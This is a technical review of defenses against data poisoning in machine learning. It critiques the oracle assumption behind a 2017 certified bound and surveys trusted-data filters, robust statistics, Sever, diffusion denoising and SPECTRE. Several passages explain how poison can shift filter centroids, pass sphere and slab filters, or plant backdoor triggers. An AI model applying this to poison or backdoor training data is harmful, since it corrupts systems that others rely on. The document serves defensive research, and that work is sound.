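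This happens whenever the poison's share of a class exceeds the share that the defender discards. If the class makes up a share p of the clean data and the defender discards a share c of it, the attacker needs

ε > pc/(1 − c).

When all the poison is in one class, a rule that discards 5% of a balanced class fails at 2.6% poison. For the spam class in Enron, which makes up 30% of the emails, the same rule fails at 1.6%. A rule that discards 30% of a balanced class fails at 21%, so it would also fail at ε = 0.3, where the poison makes up 37.5% of the class. The 2017 experiment kept the thresholds constant, which ruled out this attack. If the defender had estimated the thresholds as well as the centroids, the error could have exceeded 40%.

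Neither paper tests decoys of this type. Koh and colleagues did refit the thresholds to the poisoned data, but they designed their attacks to keep the poison inside a region fitted to clean data. The example is also a worst case, since a defender can often enforce a valid range for each feature. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, even the most extreme decoy can be only a limited distance from the class centroid.

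### Guessing the poison fraction

A higher discard rate would protect against more decoys but also remove more honest data. To choose a sensible rate, the defender needs some idea of how much poison to expect. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) criticize an earlier defense called Trim because its evaluation assumed that the defender knew the exact poison fraction, which they describe as using an oracle. Trim repeatedly fits a regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, and keeps the examples that the model fits best.

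They measured what happens without that knowledge by adding 4% poison to three datasets and running Trim with assumed fractions from zero to 10%. Trim left poison in the data when the assumed fraction was too low, and discarded clean examples that the model needed when it was too high. Both mistakes increased the error on test data. They argue that a practical defense should also do little harm when there is no poison.

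The source of the data can help a defender guess how much of it could be poisoned. One of the three datasets, used to predict safe doses of the blood thinner warfarin, pools records from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. A defender worried about one malicious contributor of typical size could plan for about 2% poison. This reasoning doesn't work when an attacker can create any number of user accounts.

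### Regularization strength

The certificate assumes that the defender limits the length of the weight vector to ρ. A defender can impose any limit without seeing clean data, and can enforce the related limit on feature vectors by rejecting longer ones. Choosing a value of ρ that gives a good classifier is harder. Developers usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out examples, but if those examples include poison, a model can lower its error by fitting the poison.

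Koh and colleagues set the regularization strength using clean data and then tested other strengths. Their results show that the choice can greatly change the damage, but not which strength a defender would choose from poisoned data. The 2017 experiments are harder to assess on this point. One reviewer complained that Steinhardt and colleagues had not reported the filter thresholds or the value of ρ, or explained how they chose them.

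### The dataset behind the bound

The bound U(θ) adds the model's loss on clean data to the worst loss that poison could cause. Computing the first term exactly requires knowing which examples are clean. Steinhardt and colleagues know this because they use benchmarks and add the poison themselves. A defender can do the same before deployment, but the result may not carry over to other data. For example, the same filter design gave a useful limit on MNIST-1-7 but not on IMDB.

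With a fixed filter, a defender could still compute a weaker bound from the submitted data. The total loss on all the submitted data is at least the total loss on the clean data, so using it in place of the clean loss never lowers the bound.

In the earlier example, a model has an average loss of 0.04 on 1,000 clean examples and a worst feasible loss of 0.2, so U is 0.10 at ε = 0.3. If the attacker submits 300 copies of the worst point, the total loss on all 1,300 examples is 100, or 0.10 per clean example. Adding 0.3 × 0.2 gives a bound of 0.16. The defender still has to assume that at least 1,000 of the 1,300 examples are clean, and still needs a filter that the poison cannot change.

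### Four ways for a bound to disappoint

An error of 40% appears to refute a certified limit of 7%. A reader might confuse four situations here, which call for different responses.

The theorem could be false, in which case some attack on the oracle filter would force a training loss above U*, and the proof would need correcting. A reviewer suspected an error in Proposition 1 but withdrew the objection. Mistakes of this type do happen in the field. Steinhardt and colleagues report in a footnote that Mei and Zhu, who had called the cost function convex in a 2015 paper on data poisoning, later told them this was incorrect.

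A bound can also be true but loose, as on Enron and IMDB, where a better calculation might lower it. A loose bound is too high, so looseness cannot explain an actual error above the bound.

A difference in poison fraction cannot reconcile the 7% limit with the 40% error, since both are for ε = 0.3. It does matter when comparing results for the fitted filter on MNIST-1-7, which appeared safe at ε = 0.05 and failed at ε = 0.3. Those results don't conflict, because they are for different amounts of poison. Suya and colleagues attacked MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.1 and found that filtering made it robust there too, though this is evidence from known attacks and not a certificate.

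The certificate is still correct, but it applies to a different defense from the one that failed. The 7% limit holds for the oracle filter, which uses the true centroids, while the 40% error occurred with a filter that estimated them from poisoned data. Nearly all the poison behind that error lay outside the oracle's feasible set, so the oracle filter would have removed it and the classifier would have trained on nearly clean data. To contradict the certificate, an attack would have to use only points that the oracle filter keeps. A defender therefore needs a better way to obtain the centroids, because the error does not come from a flaw in the proof.

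### Whether the paper hid the assumption

The published abstract of the 2017 paper lists assumptions about the size of the dataset and the effect of outliers in the clean data, but it doesn't mention an oracle. It then reports that MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish resist attack "even under a simple defense". Someone who read only the abstract would probably think the defense could be used in practice.

The oracle could arguably be left out of the list, because the theorem doesn't assume knowledge of the true centroids. Its bound applies to any fixed filter, including a list of licensed words that a defender could actually use. But this argument doesn't extend to the sentence about the results, because the filter in the experiments does use the true centroids.

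The rest of the paper is much clearer. The introduction says that the filter uses the true class centroids, and that an attacker can subvert a more realistic filter by adding enough poison. The section that defines oracle filters calls them "not implementable in practice", and the heading of the first set of experiments includes the words "Oracle Defenses". The second set repeats the image experiments with estimated centroids and shows the failure.

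One reviewer nevertheless described the weakness of data-dependent filters as "somewhat hidden" in the experimental sections and asked for more emphasis on it. The reviewer considered this result useful, though perhaps obvious in hindsight. The same reviewer warned that readers might misinterpret the word "certificate", because it has a strong meaning in complexity theory.

The introduction to an earlier version of the paper says that "no attack is possible against this oracle" and that test error on the two image datasets is at most 4%. That 4% was the highest error under the attacks tested, not a certified limit. The later version gives the certified limits instead.

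The later version also says that the method is for assessing defenses at the design stage. This doesn't justify relying on the oracle's score, because nobody can deploy a filter that uses the true centroids. The relevant test at that stage is the analysis of estimated centroids, which gives weaker guarantees.

The paper disclosed the assumption but left it out of the abstract, where disclosure mattered most. The omission does less harm at low poison fractions, because the image datasets also appeared safe up to ε = 0.05 when the centroids were estimated from poisoned data.

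### How later papers describe the result

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), a later paper, explicitly assumes that the filter is fixed. It studies sphere and slab filters for a model that learns from a stream of examples, and specifies that the attacker knows the filter and its parameters but "has no way of altering the defense". The paper's results depend on this assumption. For example, one result gives a condition under which no attacker can steer the learner to a chosen model. That condition involves the slab's direction, so a defender could not rely on it if poisoned data could change that direction.

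*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks and defenses, notes that filters require access to the training data and that a few also require a clean validation set. Readers can then check whether they have such a set before choosing a filter.

Other descriptions state only part of the condition. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) correctly calls the 2017 bound approximate and says that it applies to a defender who removes outliers first. It also objects that the accompanying attack requires full knowledge of the clean training set. The bound requires the same knowledge, but the 2021 paper does not mention true centroids.

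The shortest summaries omit the most conditions. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) credits work from 2017 with upper bounds "for linear models trained with gradient descent", mentioning neither the filter nor the oracle. Without a filter or some other limit on the features, an attacker could submit points with unlimited hinge loss, and the method would give no finite bound for any model with nonzero weights.

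Goldblum and colleagues describe the centroid filters without saying where the centroids come from. They then credit a whole group of methods with guaranteeing that the defender will identify any single point with a large effect on the model as an outlier. The 2017 certificate instead bounds the total loss from poison that the filter fails to identify, and only for a fixed filter. The survey does add that Koh and colleagues later found ways around some outlier filters.

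Müller and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They write that the sphere filter "first computes centroids in the poisoned data", and they reject both the sphere and the slab because the 2017 paper shows them failing on IMDB. The filter that failed there used the true centroids. Their doubts about the filters on IMDB are still justified, because later attacks did more damage there to filters with estimated centroids. But the evidence that estimating centroids from poisoned data is dangerous comes from MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, not from the 2017 IMDB result.

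*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) says attackers can easily break the sphere filter and several others, either by placing poisoned points close together or by optimizing them to avoid detection. But placing points close together does little against a sphere filter, and points chosen to fit inside the sphere do much more harm on some datasets than on others.

Koh and colleagues, who also produced the 2017 certificate, describe it without mentioning that it assumed an oracle when they discuss related work. In an appendix, they limit the claim to "low values of ε". That version is easier to defend, because the 2017 analysis of estimated centroids also found the image datasets safe at low ε. Their introduction cites the 2017 work as evidence that attackers can evade some filters.

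### Questions to ask about a certificate

These questions would have caught most of the misreadings above, and they apply to other certified defenses too.

- **Could someone deploy the exact defense that the bound covers?** If it uses a true mean, a known poison fraction or a clean validation set, the reader should look for a separate result on the version without it.
- **What would change if the attacker submitted different points?** Every center, direction, threshold and tuning choice needs an answer. A filter with a fixed center can still have a radius that the attacker controls.
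- **How much poison does the bound allow, and how do the authors count it?** The same attack can amount to 30% of the clean data, 23% of the combined data and 37.5% of one class.
- **Is the figure a limit on all permitted attacks or the worst result among those tested?** Both may appear in the same paragraph as a maximum error.
- **Which examples does the loss include?** A bound on the examples that survive filtering may not cover similar honest examples that the filter discards.
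- **What data did the researchers use to compute the bound?** A result for one dataset doesn't certify the same filter on another, and a bound computed from clean data may not be available once an attack has begun.

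## Calibrating a filter on trusted data

The 2017 certificate covers any filter that the poison cannot change. A defender can build such a filter from trusted data, meaning examples the defender has reason to believe the attacker did not touch. The defender computes the centroids, the slab's direction and the thresholds from these examples alone, then keeps those values fixed while filtering the submitted data.

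Freezing the filter defeats attacks that depend on moving it. Poison can no longer pull a centroid or turn the slab, and distant decoys can no longer raise a percentile threshold. An experiment on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3 gives a rough idea of the benefit. Koh and colleagues' influence attack raised test error by 1.1 percentage points when they kept the filter fixed during the search, and by 7.5 points when they refitted it along the way. The 2017 semidefinite program, which plans the filter's movement in advance, had raised test error by 39 points.

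At ε = 0.03 freezing helps much less, because the centroids hardly move anyway. Freezing also does not stop poison that the filter would have allowed from the start. The 2017 attack on IMDB, for example, got past even an oracle filter.

The defender can also use a trusted sample to estimate the clean loss in the bound U(θ), as long as the examples come from the same source as the clean data and the defender did not train the model on them. The defender still has to assume a value of ε.

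### How many trusted examples a filter needs

Let R be the typical distance of an honest example from its class centroid. The average of m independent examples is about R/√m from the true centroid. The error in the slab's direction also depends on how far apart the classes are. The table below assumes many features and centroids R/2 apart. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the share of honest examples actually rejected by a threshold meant to reject 5%.

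| Trusted examples per class | Centroid error | Tilt of the slab | Honest examples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20R | 29° | 5% ± 4.4 points |
| 100 | 0.10R | 16° | 5% ± 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.03R | 5° | 5% ± 0.7 points |

Poison at ε = 0.03 can shift the centroid of a common class by 0.06 of the sphere's radius. If that radius is close to R, a defender needs about 280 trusted examples per class to reduce the centroid's sampling error to the same size. At ε = 0.3 the shift is 0.6 of the radius, and three trusted examples per class would be enough.

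This comparison understates the value of trusted data, because sampling error spreads over every direction in which the data vary, while an attacker can put the whole shift in the most harmful one. With 784 features that vary equally, 100 trusted examples give a total error of 0.10R but only about 0.004R along any one direction. Real features vary unequally, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

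The slab is more fragile than the sphere. If the slab is tilted by 16 degrees, a poisoned point that moves a distance R along it can get 0.27R closer to the other class without raising its slab score. This 0.27R is just over half the distance between the centroids.

Another error comes from using the same examples to compute the centroid and the threshold. An average lies closer to the examples that went into it than to new ones. With 100 trusted examples and 784 normally distributed features of equal variance, a new honest example is about 1% farther from the estimated centroid than a trusted one. Distances in so many dimensions vary by only about 2.5% between examples, so this 1% difference is enough to make a threshold meant to reject 5% of honest examples reject about 11%. The defender can avoid this by computing the centroid from one half of the trusted sample and the threshold from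 the other half.

### Clean initialization in online learning

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* works out what frozen filters can guarantee for a model that learns from a stream. The defender computes the class centroids from a clean initialization set. The model is a logistic regression classifier whose weights change slightly after each example that passes the filter. For an example x with label y, the change is a positive multiple of yx, so a positive example moves the weights in the direction of x and a negative example moves them in the opposite direction.

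The attacker knows the whole stream, can insert points anywhere in it, and wants the final weights to match a chosen target. Suppose the centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the weights start at zero, and the target is (−1, 0), which reverses every correct prediction.

- **Radius 1.5.** Every positive example that passes the sphere filter has a horizontal coordinate of at least 0.5, and every negative example has one of at most −0.5. All of them raise the horizontal weight, so it can never fall below zero. The attack is impossible with any number of poisoned points.
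- **Radius 2.5.** A positive example at (−0.5, 0) now passes and lowers the horizontal weight. The sphere also contains the origin, so the attacker can use short vectors in any direction to steer the weights precisely. The paper proves that this works quickly. Each halving of the remaining error takes about the same number of poisoned points.

More generally, the attack succeeds quickly if the radius exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid. The attack is ruled out if typical examples of both classes push the weights away from the target and the radius is small enough. To find the largest such radius, measure how far each centroid extends along the line from the starting weights to the target, and take the smaller length. In some cases, the theorem does not determine whether the attack succeeds. For a target of (−1, 1), the smaller length is 1.41, which leaves radii between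 1.41 and 2 undecided.

The slab filter limits only a point's position along the line joining the centroids. In the example, a slab that extends 1.5 units either side of each centroid blocks every attack that needs to lower the horizontal weight, however far the poison is from that line. If the slab extends more than 2 units, the attack succeeds quickly.

Ruling out one target guarantees much less than bounding the loss. The 1.5-unit slab lets through a positive example at (1, 3), which raises the vertical weight three times as much as the horizontal one. An attacker could use such points to make the model depend mainly on a feature unrelated to the classes.

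The experiments covered MNIST-1-7, pictures of bags and sandals, a breast cancer dataset with nine features, and IMDB reviews reduced to 100 features. The conditions that rule out an attack held even for some slabs that kept 70% to 80% of clean examples, and over a wider range of thresholds than for the sphere. In a second set of tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, at positions fixed in advance and without seeing future examples. The slab gave the best protection on all four datasets. The sphere did better than a plain limit on vector length on all but IMDB.

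These results favor the slab more than the earlier experiments on fixed datasets do. On Enron at 3% poison, Koh and colleagues found that the slab lowered the test error by only a few percentage points. The first set of online attacks aimed for the exact reverse of the clean model, a kind of target that a slab blocks well. The defender also had information beyond the initialization set, because the researchers set the thresholds at percentiles of the clean examples in the stream. A real defender would have to take those percentiles from the initialization set.

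A frozen filter can also fail badly. The paper constructs a task with 10,000 features in which each clean example has a single nonzero feature, so it gives the model information about only one weight. The filter rejects any vector longer than 1, but a poisoned vector of length 1 passes and can shift all 10,000 weights. An attacker who adds one poisoned point for every ten clean ones can, with probability above 0.99, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

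### Testing submitted points against trusted ones

Some older schemes use trusted examples to judge submitted points one at a time. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), proposed for spam filters in 2008, drops examples that lower a model's accuracy. As Koh and colleagues describe it, the defender trains one model on a trusted set and another on the same set plus one submitted example, and rejects the example if the two models differ significantly.

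In a small test on SpamBayes, RONI caught every email in a dictionary attack, which fills spam with ordinary words. The training sets had only 20 messages, so a single email could have a measurable effect. Adding an attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. RONI could not detect emails designed to block one particular future message, because they did little to reduce accuracy on the test messages.

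Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues object in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) that retraining for every example takes a lot of computation and can overfit when the dataset is small. Their own defense fits an outlier detector to the trusted examples of each class and sets the threshold at a percentile of those examples' scores. One version scores a submitted point by the distance to its fifth-nearest trusted neighbor. Copies of a poisoned point don't count as neighbors, so clustered attacks can't use them to pass this filter as they could with the ordinary nearest-neighbor filter.

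The results below are for this version, with a threshold at the 99th percentile and ε = 0.2. Spambase is a collection of spam and ordinary email.

| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted examples | Error without poison or filter | Error with poison, no filter | Error with poison and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 200 | 200 | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 800 | 800 | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

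The attacks in these tests were designed without regard to the filter, and they tended to produce distant points that it could easily catch. Flipping the labels of real emails did less damage but was harder to stop. In one label-flipping test on Spambase, filtering lowered the error only from 18.0% to 14.9%.

The trusted sets were also as large as the training sets, so a defender who trained only on trusted data should expect about the same error as without poison. On MNIST-1-7, training on only the 800 trusted images would have given an expected error of about 3.7% instead of 7.0%.

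### Too much trusted data or too little

Koh and colleagues describe this as a general dilemma. A defender with enough trusted data to train on doesn't need a filter, but one with very little may reject legitimate examples that look different from it. They leave open whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without reducing accuracy too much.

Suppose 2% of honest emails are in a second language. A trusted sample of 100 emails has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 50 has a 36% chance. A nearest-neighbor filter fitted to a sample that contains none might reject every email in that language. Honest data also change over time, so a frozen filter needs new trusted examples now and then.

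A trusted dataset can be large enough to calibrate a filter but too small to train a good classifier, because estimating a centroid can take far fewer examples than training a classifier. A few hundred examples locate a centroid to within a small fraction of R, even with tens of thousands of features. On IMDB, by contrast, a classifier trained on 25,000 clean reviews misclassifies 12% of reviews. Calibrating on trusted data would be most useful for a task like this, but on IMDB the sphere and slab defenses failed even with the true centroids.

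Attackers can also target the trusted set itself. Koh and colleagues are especially concerned about clean-label attacks, which alter an example slightly but leave its label correct, so a person checking it sees nothing wrong. Their own attacks instead use wrong labels, which a human reviewer might well notice.

Slight contamination of the trusted data has a limited effect on a centroid. If 1% of a class's trusted examples are poisoned, and the poisoned examples all lie within r of the estimated centroid, they shift it by at most about 0.01r. Other defenses that use trusted data can be far more sensitive to contamination.

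### Looking for clean data in a poisoned set

A defender who collects all their data from the web may have no trusted source, and would have to pick out clean examples from the poisoned data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) first measured how much a few missed poisoned examples affect defenses that rely on a small clean set. They tested five such defenses, including the three below. All three work on images, and the second targets backdoors.

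| Purpose of the defense | Poison in the "clean" set | Result with a truly clean set | Result with the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Detects 99.95% of poison | Detects 3.11% |
| Removing a backdoor from a trained model | 8 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 12.6% of the time | 81.8% of the time |
| Training despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

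Human inspection did not reliably catch poisoned data. In one study, 48 people recruited from data-labeling companies each inspected 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, of which 10% were poisoned. They caught about 92% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, 89% when the attacker had changed both image and label, and less than 14% when the attacker had changed only the image. They also rejected about 9% of the clean photographs.

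At these rates, inspection would reduce the share of mislabeled images from 10% to about 1%. For attacks that change only the image, it would reduce the share of poisoned images only from 10% to about 9.5%.

Automatic methods were unreliable too. One keeps the images closest to their class mean, which amounts to a very strict sphere filter fitted to poisoned data. The researchers tested it against BadNets, an attack that adds a small pattern to images and changes their labels. In the attacked class, 63% of the images the method selected were clean, compared with 66.7% for random selection.

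Zeng and colleagues propose their own method, also called META-SIFT, which looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. They reason that poisoned images differ from clean ones in some way, so a model trained only on clean images should have a high loss on poisoned ones. There are far too many splits to try them all, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the low-weight images. It repeats this with several models and randomly altered copies of the images, averages the weights, and selects the images with the highest averages in each class.

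On CIFAR-10, the method selected 1,000 clean images under each of the 12 attacks tested. The researchers also tried two ways of disguising the poison with noise designed to fool the method, and the selected images were still clean. The method assumes that poison is a minority of each class. It could reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for many defenses but too little to train a good model.

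These results don't show that a sphere or slab calibrated on the selected images would be safe. The tests did not include clustered attacks like those that worked on Enron and IMDB. Even if every selected image were clean, the filter would not be fixed, because different poison could lead the method to select different clean images. The selection also favors images that models classify consistently, so a threshold based on these typical images could be too tight and reject many unusual but clean images.

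### Trusting a pretrained model

A defender without trusted examples could detect outliers using a trusted generative model that someone else trained, since such models learn what realistic data look like. Koh and colleagues are skeptical because, for many distributions, including bell curves, an attacker can substantially skew the data's averages with points that even a perfect generative model would accept.

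*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) repairs images instead of rejecting them. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noisy images back into realistic ones. The defender adds random noise to every training image, removes it with the diffusion model, and trains a classifier on the results. The noise tends to mask the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model then removes both.

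To obtain a certificate, the defender repeats the whole process many times and takes a majority vote among the classifiers. Let σ be the strength of the noise and p a lower limit, at high confidence, on the share of classifiers that agree about a test image. The vote cannot change as long as the attacker's total change to the training images is smaller than

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The certificate covers changes to existing images, whereas the 2017 bound covers added points.

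With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.58. By the paper's conversion, changing every pixel value in one CIFAR-10 image by 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 amounts to 3.48. The main tests allowed changes of about this size, and in some cases up to 6.43, in each of up to 500 images. The certificate at this setting therefore would not cover even one image changed by the full amount the tests allowed.

The defense did much better in practice than its certified guarantee. When the defender fine-tuned an existing classifier, noise of σ = 0.1 cut the success rate of one attack, Bullseye Polytope, from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. When the defender trained from scratch, noise of σ = 0.25 cut the success rate of another attack, Witches' Brew, from 65% to 3%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 71.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every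 time at σ = 0.1. Hong and colleagues conclude that either current attacks are far from the worst possible or the certificate is loose.

The certificate assumes that the "off-the-shelf" diffusion model stays the same whatever the attacker does to the classifier's training set. The proof does not require the diffusion model's own training data to be clean. But an attacker who posts images online might get them into both datasets. The diffusion model would then change with the attack, and the guarantee would no longer hold, just as the 2017 bound does not hold for a filter fitted to poisoned data. If the diffusion model is fixed but has a hidden flaw, the guarantee still holds, but the classifiers might all agree on a wrong answer.

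The practical results may also depend on the diffusion model's training data. If the model was trained on the original versions of the benchmark images, it may repair them better than it would repair a defender's new data.

One of the paper's techniques for improving accuracy violates the requirement that poison can affect the classifier only through the noisy images. The defender first trains the classifier briefly on the submitted images, without added noise, and then switches to the denoised ones. The classifier's starting weights then depend directly on the poisoned images, so the proof does not apply, although Hong and colleagues say that the guarantee still holds. They also try starting from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, which avoids the problem if the attacker had no influence over that classifier either.

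## Filters that resist poison in their own data

A defender without trusted examples has to fit the filter to poisoned data, and each poisoned point shifts an ordinary average. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, studies estimates that a minority of bad points can shift only slightly. Its older methods either become inaccurate on data with many features or take too long to compute. Efficient methods for such data appeared in 2016, in papers including *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*.

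Here, q is the poisoned share of the points used for an estimate. At ε = 0.03, q is 2.9% for the whole dataset, or 5.7% for one of two equal-sized classes if all the poison carries that class's label.

### Why distance is a weak test in high dimension

Suppose clean data have d independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of its d squared features, which average 1 each, so its distance is about √d. With 10,000 features, nearly every clean point lies between 98 and 102 units from the mean.

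An attacker who controls 3% of the data can put that 3% at one spot 100 units from the mean. This moves the mean by 0.03 × 100 = 3 units. A sphere filter can't stop the attack even if it uses the true mean, because the poisoned points are no farther from it than honest ones. A radius small enough to exclude them would also exclude about half the honest data.

A shift of three units is only 3% of the sphere's radius, but it is large compared with the honest points' standard deviation of 1 unit along any single direction. Two classes with centroids 6 units apart would barely overlap, and this attack could move one centroid halfway to the other.

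The poisoned points are easy to spot along the line from the mean to the poison, because they are 100 units out and clean points are rarely beyond 4. Distance from the centroid hides this difference by combining all 10,000 directions, so the defender needs a way to find the direction of the poison.

### Replacing the mean with a median

The coordinatewise median takes the median of each feature separately. Suppose the data has 10,000 features and the attacker puts the 3% of poison at (1, 1, …, 1), which is 100 units from the mean. Each feature's median then rises by about 0.039, to the value that 51.5% of honest points fall below. Across all the features, this shifts the coordinatewise median by 0.039 × √10,000 = 3.9 units, while the same poison shifts the mean by 3 units.

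Moving the poison farther away does not help the attacker against the median. At ten times the distance, the poison would move the mean by 30 units but the median still by only 3.9. But in both examples the error grows with √d. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out the same weakness in the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. The Tukey median avoids this weakness by checking the data along every direction, but computing it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general.

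### Spectral filtering

Diakonikolas and Kane's survey explains a faster approach, which relies on the fact that poisoned points that shift the mean also raise the variance. To move the mean by δ in some direction, the poisoned points must lie an average of δ/q from the true mean in that direction, which adds at least about δ²/q to the variance there. The table uses q = 0.03 and a clean variance of 1.

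| Shift in the mean | Average displacement of the poison | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

An attack can't move the mean far without adding far too much variance in some direction. Poison scattered in random directions may be impossible to detect, but its effects on the mean mostly cancel, so the defender can leave it in.

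The filter works as follows.

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is close to the most that clean data should have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring share q and set the rest to zero.
5. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every point whose score reaches it, and return to step 1.

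In the attack with all the poison at one spot, the poison shifts the estimated mean 3 units toward itself, so each poisoned point scores (100 − 3)² = 9,409. These points make up the top 3% of scores, and every honest point has a score of zero. The first round therefore removes all the poisoned points and no honest ones.

Koh and colleagues' singular-value filter does almost the reverse, because it treats the directions of greatest variation as normal.

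In harder cases the filter also removes honest points. The proof shows that whenever the variance is too high, poisoned points account for at least half of the total score. A point's chance of removal is proportional to its score, so on average each round removes at least as many poisoned points as honest ones. With probability at least 2/3, the filter finishes before it has removed too many honest points. Reducing the weights of suspicious points, instead of deleting them at random, eliminates this chance of failure.

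### What the error bounds assume

The next table compares the errors for q = 0.03 and d = 10,000. The bounds for spectral filtering leave out constant factors, so the last two figures show only the rough scale.

| Estimate | Clean data | Error grows with | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean after removing distant points | Bell curve, variance 1 | q√d | 3 |
| Coordinatewise median | Bell curve, variance 1 | q√d | 3.9 |
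| Spectral filter | Tails no heavier than a bell curve's, variance 1 in every direction | q√log(1/q) | 0.06 |
| Spectral filter | Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√q | 0.17σ |

No method can improve on the last two bounds by more than a constant factor under the same assumptions. Unlike sampling error, the error they bound doesn't shrink to zero as more data arrive, because the attacker's share of the data stays the same.

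The last row needs the weakest assumption about the shape of the data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) showed that the filter works under this assumption. Jacob Steinhardt, the first author of the 2017 certificate, also studied robust estimates for data with bounded moments, such as variance. Many of the bounds in Steinhardt's doctoral thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), rely on "resilience", which means that deleting a small share of the clean points can't move their mean far.

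The defender still needs a limit on the variance of the clean data, because without one a few poisoned points can make the true mean impossible to recover. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) suggests estimating this limit from a small set of clean examples. This requires trusted data, though only to estimate a single number. The defender also has to supply a value for q.

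The theory also requires many examples. For data with bounded variance, the required number is proportional to d/q, up to logarithmic factors. At q = 0.03, all four datasets have fewer than d/q examples, even with all classes counted together.

| Dataset | Clean training examples | d/q |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 26,000 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 68,000 |
| Enron | 4,137 | 172,000 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 2,980,000 |

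Without the constants, this comparison can't show whether MNIST-1-7 qualifies, but IMDB falls short by a factor of more than 100. The filter may still work on such data, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

### Sever

An accurate centroid is useful only if it leads to a better classifier. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies spectral filtering to each example's effect on training. The method trains a model and computes the gradient of each example's loss at the trained weights. It then subtracts the average gradient, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and removes the examples whose gradients extend farthest along it. The defender retrains on the remaining examples and repeats the process.

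Sever looks for gradients that are large and point in similar directions. Poison acts on a linear classifier through the sum of its gradients, so it must produce this pattern to change the model much.

Its main theorem covers the whole procedure, including the filter's response to the poison. The theorem requires the clean gradients to have limited variance in every direction, at every set of weights the model might reach. For hinge loss, it also requires that few clean points lie near any one dividing plane. The final loss is then within roughly q^(1/4) of the best possible, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. At q = 0.03, q^(1/4) is 0.42, while the clean hinge loss on MNIST-1-7 is only 0.03. The theorem shows that the error need not grow with the number of features, but it can't certify a useful error rate for these datasets.

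The experiments were more encouraging. The researchers attacked Enron with the methods from the 2018 version of Koh and colleagues' paper, using many settings. They compared Sever with filters that removed the same number of points but scored them by distance, loss or gradient length, and with a method that trains on random subsets.

| Poison fraction | Worst error with Sever, two rounds | Worst error with the other defenses |
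|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| 0.03 | 13.5% | Higher than Sever's |

At ε = 0.03, Sever kept the error to 7% or less against 42 of 48 attacks. In the other six, the first model classified some poisoned points correctly with zero loss, so their gradients were zero and they received low scores. After the filter removed other poison, the retrained model misclassified these points and they began to do harm. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six.

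The researchers chose the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded, and they tested it against the same poisoned points. An attacker who expected three rounds might hide some points for longer. The researchers also helped the defender in these tests by tuning the regularization on clean data and setting the removal rate from the true poison fraction.

Sever also helped with regression. On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% poison, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defenses and 1.23 without poison. Most of the other defenses did worse than no filter under attacks tuned to beat them, because they mainly discarded good data.

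Diakonikolas and colleagues identify a common problem for Sever. Real data often vary widely in a few directions even without poison, so Sever may miss poison in a direction with less variation.

### SPECTRE and robust covariance

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for backdoor attacks. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) had found that images carrying a trigger tend to leave a trace in the covariance of a network's internal features. Its defense scores each image along the direction of greatest variance, which works only if the poison lies in that direction.

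Suppose clean features have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Poison makes up 2.5% of the data and sits 6 units from the mean in the second direction, which raises the variance there to about 1.9. The older defense checks the direction of greatest variance, which is the first, and misses the poison. SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance robustly and rescales the data so that clean points have a variance of 1 in every direction. The second direction then has the greatest variance, at about 1.9.

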